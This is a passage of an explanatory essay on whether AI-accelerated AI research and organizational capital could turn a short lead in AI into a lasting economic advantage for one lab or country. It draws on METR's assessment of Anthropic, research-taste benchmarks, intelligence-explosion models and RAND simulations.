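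Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude also collaborated on more than 90 percent of the research, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. Even if the 26 percent is right, the bottleneck formula implies that doing that share of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times faster, so any larger gain has to come from the work that people and Claude share.

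METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the speed-up directly. It takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

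The main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

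METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that laboratories also need computing power to test ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra computing power cuts AI's share to under half. The two estimates measure somewhat different things. If better AI led Anthropic to spend more on experiments, AI still started the acceleration, but a rival with equally good AI and fewer chips could not copy all of it.

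Anthropic has publicly been more cautious than METR. In August the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR worked from a private version of the same document and calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

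If the pace of progress doubled, a six-month lead would amount to about a year of progress at the old pace. That is a real change, but much smaller than the one in the example.

### Can AI decide which experiments to run?

Besides programming, research requires choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI couldn't do this, people would remain the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, such as fine-tuning a model or choosing the text to train it on. Each model or expert designed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

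Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given result. If the expert took 40 hours on a chip and the model took 20, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

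However, the quality of the final results improved at a steady rate, doubling about every 14.6 months, even though recent models reached a good result much sooner. The tasks were also unusually convenient, because each ran on one chip and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect.

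None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weak evidence that people are more inventive. It mostly shows that careful tuning and recombination were enough for these tasks, but they may not be enough for the discoveries AI research will need later.

TasteVal also gave the models a problem to work on, and choosing the problem may be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for a coin toss. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers later published in the same fields. The AI agents often found the right general direction but did much worse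 at turning it into the specific approaches people pursued. This test would penalize a brilliant idea that nobody else had, so it measures resemblance to human researchers better than it measures good judgment.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

A lasting acceleration would be more serious than a single jump in speed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that it could happen without new chips. Once AI can do all of AI research, a laboratory could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers would find better training methods and more efficient designs, and the laboratory could then run more and better researchers on the same chips.

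Against this, the easiest improvements come first. The balance depends on a quantity called r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If the number of automated researchers rises in step with efficiency, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

Suppose the last doubling took a year. If r is 2, the next takes about eight and a half months, and the one after that about six. If r is 0.5, the next takes two years, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year.

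Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the research effort behind it had grown, and concluded that r is probably above 1. In a follow-up with Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson guessed that such an explosion had a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. If ten years of progress took one year, a six-month lead would become a gap of five years' progress at the old pace.

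### Limits on the acceleration

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas, and training a new model can take months. If it takes three, a leader that is six months ahead can finish only two successive generations before the follower reaches the leader's current level. Eth and Davidson accept that these limits would slow progress, but expect more efficient methods to shorten both experiments and training. TasteVal partly supports this, since a model that needs half as much computing time for the same result partly makes up for a shortage of chips.

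The newest economic analysis gives less support for an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising.

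Their threshold is high partly because discoveries get harder. In fields from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research. AI software has improved so fast that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, halving about every nine months. But Cunningham and colleagues note that such progress has depended on ever more computing power, so it may not continue at the same rate with a fixed number of chips.

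Jaffe and Sherburn added their own results to this model to account for better experiments, a source of progress that Cunningham and colleagues had left for later work. With this addition, acceleration sustains itself over most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, acceleration sustains itself in at most half the range. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that efficiency on small tasks carries over to experiments on thousands of chips.

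These limits matter less for the size of the lead than for whether research keeps accelerating. A single jump to four times the old pace would quadruple the gap, even if the pace never rose again. The argument from slow payoffs therefore holds only if the limits keep that jump small or the follower speeds up too.

### Can the follower copy the leader's progress?

So far, followers have always shared in the leader's progress. Companies learn from rivals' papers and products, train on their models' answers and hire their staff. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In the example, if a follower could promptly copy half of the leader's discoveries, it would be behind by about 12 months of progress at the old pace instead of 24.

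Anthropic takes this possibility seriously. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Discoveries might be easier to keep secret if AI agents make them, because fewer people would know enough to take them to a competitor. But someone could still get the automated researchers by stealing the model.

Copying does less about a shortage of chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

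(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory had AI researchers as productive as the leader's but a ninth of the computing power, which is Parrack's estimate of the overall ratio between the two countries. It would progress at about 37 percent of the leader's rate (1/9 to the power of 0.45). If the leader moved at four times the old pace, the follower would move at about 1.5 times the old pace, as in the middle row of the table. This overstates the follower's pace, because running the AI researchers also takes chips.

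By the same formula, China should have fallen steadily further behind in recent years. Instead it stayed only months behind, probably because copying made up for much of the shortage. The most important uncertainty about the lead is whether that continues. A follower that needs six months to reproduce each discovery can keep the lead to six months of calendar time, however fast the leader moves, but only if it has enough chips to use what it copies.

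### From better models to power

A laboratory with a large lead in capability has, at first, only better models. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve mainly at the narrow skills that AI research rewards, such as optimizing programs against a clear score. A laboratory 24 months ahead on those skills could have a much smaller lead in medicine, logistics or military planning.

For uses that depend on wide adoption, calendar time still matters most. In a ten-year rollout, extending a lead from six months to 26 months would raise the largest gap in adoption from about 5 percentage points to about 23. Much better AI could widen either gap by shortening the rollout, but approvals and construction would limit how much it could be shortened.

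The size of the capability gap matters more in contests where success requires passing a threshold. AISI measured a doubling every 4.7 months in the length of hacking tasks that AI can automate. At that rate, a 24-month gap would let the leader automate tasks about 34 times as long as its rival can, compared with 2.4 times for a six-month gap, so the leader might get into networks it couldn't break into before.

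Weapons would take longer. Automated scientists could design a missile interceptor in a week, but a government would still have to pay for it, test it against real missiles and build thousands. The laboratory might also refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons. In the example's top row, the leader has only six months to get its interceptors built before the follower can design the same ones.

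## Can slowly built organizational capital make an early lead permanent?

The last premise of the argument from slow payoffs is that early gains do not compound. The follower has to reorganize as well as the leader, and it starts later. Skeptics usually count slow reorganization in the follower's favor, because the follower can get a comparable model before the leader has finished reorganizing. But if the companies that reorganize first also get better at the next round of reorganization, the leader's head start could keep growing after both countries have the same models.

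The J-curve model gives a reason to expect an early lead to become permanent. The earliest adopters start to benefit from their intangible capital while others are still paying to build theirs, and can spend the extra income on more reorganization.

A simple formula separates a head start that grows from one that fades. Let G be the leader's extra intangible capital. Each year a fraction d of that capital becomes obsolete, and each unit of it lets its owner build r more units, through higher profits or better skills. If the countries are otherwise alike,

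yearly change in G = (r − d) × G.

Economists commonly assume that research and development loses 15 percent of its value a year. With d at 15 percent and r at zero, half of the head start disappears in a little over four years. With r at 10 percent, losing half takes about 14 years. With r at 20 percent, the follower never catches up, but the head start takes about 14 years to double, so a small lead stays small for a long time.

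### Digital capital in the largest companies

Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, measured "digital capital," the intangible capital that American companies built around computers. Daniel Rock, one of the researchers, gives the example of a company that spends $10 million on hardware and software and another $100 million on reorganizing around them.

The researchers used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many technology workers each company employed from 1987 to 2016, then calculated how much of its market value went with those workers. To separate the price of digital capital from its quantity, they assumed that building it quickly is expensive:

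price = 1 + 3 × g,

where g is the yearly growth of a company's digital capital. If it grows by 10 percent a year, each dollar of it is worth $1.30 once it is in place, because a rival would have to bear the same disruption to build it. Under this assumption, growing by 50 percent in one year causes five times as much disruption per unit of new capital as growing by 10 percent. A follower therefore can't cheaply make up for a late start by doing everything at once.

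In a sample of 277 long-established companies, the average company had digital capital equal to about a quarter of its physical capital by 2016. The most valuable tenth of companies held most of the digital capital, and the less valuable half had accumulated almost none. The sample leaves out Google, Facebook and Amazon, which are younger, so it probably understates the concentration. Digital capital was most closely associated with productivity two or three years later, so a rival that starts copying now would wait about that long to benefit.

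These results fit the idea that early leads compound, but they don't establish it. Tambe and colleagues grouped the companies by their market value at the end of the period. A company that led in 1995 and then declined would not be in the top group, so the companies in that group were bound to look as if their lead had been growing. A better test would follow the leaders of 1995 forward. Digital capital per employee also stopped becoming more concentrated after 2008, and most of the overall increase came from information, finance and professional services, with no significant change in manufacturing or trade.

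Relying on share prices is another weakness. The estimated value of the average company's digital capital rose to about $5 billion in the dot-com boom and then fell by half. The researchers attribute much of that swing to changes in price, but to correct for it they assume that investors are roughly right over long periods. At a seminar described in Luohan Academy's *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, Neil Thompson of MIT asked why share prices should measure digital capital and not just the supply and demand for shares.

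### America's advantage in using computers

Better organization can also help a whole country, even when its rivals can buy the same machines. American output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2006, compared with 1.4 percent in Europe, although computers cost about the same in both places. Europe's output per hour had grown faster in the previous 15 years. After 1995, its growth lagged mostly in industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade.

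In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen tested whether American management was part of the reason. They studied more than 11,000 workplaces in Britain, where American and other companies faced the same laws, workers and customers. American-owned workplaces got more out of their computers than those owned by other foreign companies.

Takeovers provide the best evidence that management caused this. British workplaces got no unusual benefit from computers before American companies bought them. Two or three years after the takeover, in industries that used computers heavily, doubling computer capital per worker was associated with about 7 percent more output per worker, compared with about 2 percent in workplaces that British companies had taken over. The American advantage did not appear in the first year. In data from seven European countries, most of the advantage was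 linked to how American companies hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people.

The American lead in growth therefore lasted at least a decade, even though the technology was available everywhere. But 0.8 percentage points a year for 11 years adds up to only about 9 percent, and management was probably not the only cause. The takeovers also show that new owners can transfer a way of working in two or three years, though a company that has to imitate from outside may need longer.

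### How followers catch up

Companies also learn from rivals by hiring their staff. *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* estimates that over two decades, technology investments by the firms a company hired from added 20 to 30 percent as much to its productivity growth as its own technology investments did.

Technical skill seems to travel more easily than organization. Wu, Jin and Hitt (2014), in *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?*, found that companies became more productive by hiring technology workers from many different employers. For other staff, hiring from a close-knit group of employers worked better. Their explanation is that organizational practices are hard to transfer without frequent contact. Workers also move less freely between the United States and China than between two American companies, so hiring probably does less to close a national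 gap.

AI could make organizational knowledge either harder or easier to copy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply if AI did the research, because no person would know the secrets. A company run largely by AI agents would likewise have few employees for a rival to hire. But its routines would exist as software and written instructions, which a thief could copy in seconds, while the habits of a factory's workforce are much harder to steal.

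New models can also make old investments worthless. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of their study, found that digital capital had mostly lost value at about the same rate as research and development, but seemed to be losing it faster as AI spread. If the yearly loss doubled from 15 to 30 percent, a company that didn't reinvest would lose half of its head start in about two years instead of four. For example, a company might spend two years building checks around a model that makes many mistakes. If the next model rarely makes them, a competitor that waited can skip most of that work.

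### RAND's model of compounding

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Tobias Sytsma, RAND, 2026) models a leader and a follower, which can be countries or groups of countries. The model has no separate measure of organizational capital. The closest thing is "deployment," the extent to which an economy has turned AI into useful labor.

The income gap between the two is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz).

Here y is income per person, κ is ordinary capital per person, x is the quality of technology and z is deployment, all in logarithms. The symbol Δ means the leader's value minus the follower's, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. A gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10 percent ahead, and a gap of 4.6 means the leader's value is about 100 times the follower's.

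Suppose the technology gap is 0.2 and the deployment gap is 0.1. With equal capital, the income gap is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the leader's income is about 23 percent higher. Higher productivity then attracts investment until the capital gap reaches 0.3. The income gap is then also 0.3, so the leader's income is about 35 percent higher.

After the leader's initial advantages fade, the gaps change according to these equations, in which h is the hardware available to run AI:

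yearly change in Δx = λ(x)Δx + βΔz

yearly change in Δz = ρΔx + λ(z)Δz

yearly change in Δh = μΔy + λ(h)Δh.

When the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, the model also slows deployment and limits learning to what the hardware can run.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ(x) | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ(z) | Catch-up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
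| λ(h) | Catch-up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The sign of λ(x) matters most. If it is negative, copying tends to close the technology gap. If it is positive, better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than copying helps the follower, and the gap grows by itself.

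A lead can still grow when λ(x) is negative, if use and improvement reinforce each other strongly enough. With plentiful hardware, this happens when

βρ > λ(x)λ(z).

If both catch-up rates are −0.2, the right side is 0.04. The left side is 0.01 when β and ρ are each 0.1, so the gap closes, and 0.09 when they are each 0.3, so the gap grows.

When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the loop runs through income. The leader earns more, buys more chips, uses more AI and learns from using it. The gap then grows if

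βμ > λ(x)(λ(h) + μ).

If λ(x) is −0.2, λ(h) is −0.25 and μ is 0.05, the right side is 0.04. The left side is 0.025 when β is 0.5, so the follower catches up, but it rises to 0.045 when β is 0.9, and the follower falls further behind. A shortage of chips can therefore slow both countries at first and later protect the lead of the country that can afford more of them.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

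Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from these ranges, giving the leader an initial advantage that lasted between 3 and 24 months. In half of the runs capital was fast, meaning investment responded immediately to higher productivity, and in the other half investment responded gradually.

| Length of initial advantage | Gap closes (fast capital) | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold (fast capital) | 100-fold gap within 20 years (fast capital) | 100-fold gap within 20 years (slow capital) |
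|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converge no matter how long the head start lasts. The feedbacks determine whether the gap grows, and the head start mainly affects how large it gets within 20 years.

A 100-fold gap is extreme. To reach it from equality in two decades, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. The runs that reached it took about ten years on average, and 96 percent of them included self-reinforcing AI progress. In runs where the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income by year 20 was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's.

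### How far the assumptions determine the results

These shares depend on how often Sytsma's parameter ranges produce each kind of world, so they are not probabilities. The simulation draws λ(x) evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5 percent of draws (0.5 ÷ 0.8) assume self-reinforcing progress from the start, and in those runs the gap always grows. At most 37.5 percent of runs could therefore converge, and about 20 percent did, which is more than half of those that could.

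The published counts allow a rough reweighting. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ(x), and 1,942 of those reached a 100-fold gap, or 78 percent. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5 percent. Keeping everything else in the model the same, the overall share would change as follows:

| Share of runs with self-reinforcing progress | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
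| None | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5%, as in the simulations | 51% |

A reader who doubts that AI progress will reinforce itself should therefore expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the headline result implies. The upper limit for λ(x) is also a rough guess. Sytsma assumes that automation makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals copy it. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

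So far, little evidence suggests that a technology gap grows by itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites figures showing that the best American model's lead in test scores over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. In 2026 the best Chinese model was still only months behind. But both measurements come mostly from before AI did much of the leading companies' research, so they are weak evidence about what happens next.

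The model also keeps λ(x) constant for 20 years. If λ(x) is 0.2, a log technology gap of 0.1 grows to about 5.5 in that time, even without the other feedbacks, so a 10 percent advantage becomes a more than 200-fold one. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, the gap could level off at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of national AI competition, separates copying from research. Copying closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap every month. If that fraction is a tenth and the leader's research adds one point more each month than the follower's, the gap settles at ten points. The leader stays ahead permanently, but the gap widens further only if its research advantage keeps growing.

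The head starts in the RAND simulations are also large. A six-month initial advantage there means that the leader spends six months pulling away in technology, deployment and hardware together, which is different from being six months ahead. In the middle of Sytsma's range, the technology and deployment gaps would each reach 0.25 by the end of those six months, before feedback and catch-up. With fast capital, the leader's income would then be about 65 percent higher. By comparison, a six-month lead in the earlier adoption calculation never produced a gap of more than 25 percent of starting output, even if the rollout took only a year.

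Part of the reason is that better technology raises income directly in the model, without waiting for wider deployment, which removes much of the delay in question. The simulations can show how early gains might compound, but not that a country would get such large gains within months.

### When people remain necessary

RAND's main model assumes that AI can do every job a person can, so human labor never limits output. If AI does the work of 99 people for each human worker, the economy has 100 times as much labor as it would with people alone. In practice, some jobs may still need a person.

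An appendix relaxes this assumption using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily AI can replace human labor. The total labor available for each human worker becomes

L = (1 + M^ε)^(1/ε), with ε = (σ − 1) ÷ σ,

where M is the amount of AI labor for each human worker. The effect of adding more AI depends on σ. When AI labor is already 100 times human labor, increasing it by another 1 percent has these effects:

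| How easily AI replaces people | Increase in total labor |
|---|---|
| Perfectly (the main model) | 0.99% |
| Fairly easily (σ = 2) | 0.91% |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 0.01% |

Sytsma concludes in the appendix that needing some human labor weakens the feedback from deployment at first, but that this effect disappears as AI becomes dominant. The formula supports that conclusion only when σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, human labor becomes the bottleneck, and adding AI eventually does almost nothing. The gap could still grow, because better technology could raise income through x, but the feedback from using AI to earning more from it would be much weaker. Sytsma did not run new simulations with this version of the model, so nobody knows how far the 20-year results would change.

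Even AI that works independently may not favor the country that starts ahead. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China and finds a stable American lead while AI assists people. Once AI produces things by itself, output depends more on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the United States. To do so, China would need more chips to run the agents than it has now.

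### Quick advantages and durable ones

Organizational capital takes years to build and even longer to pay off, so it is a poor way to win a quick advantage. It is better suited to a lasting one, because it can keep growing after a rival has the same models. However, the American advantage with computers was still modest after 11 years, and economic dominance would need much stronger feedback than the evidence from companies shows.

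A slow advantage also gives the follower time to respond. Sytsma simulated a follower that restricts the leader's hardware and slows its research once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one when AI progress was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 percent when it was. Sytsma assumes that the follower can impose these restrictions, which would be hard for a country with a fifth of its rival's income.

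The country with the best models may not gain a durable advantage. In a shorter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage without the best models. Jackson (2026) adds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country could gain a decisive edge over time by coping slightly better with AI accidents. A six-month lead in models would do little to secure either advantage.
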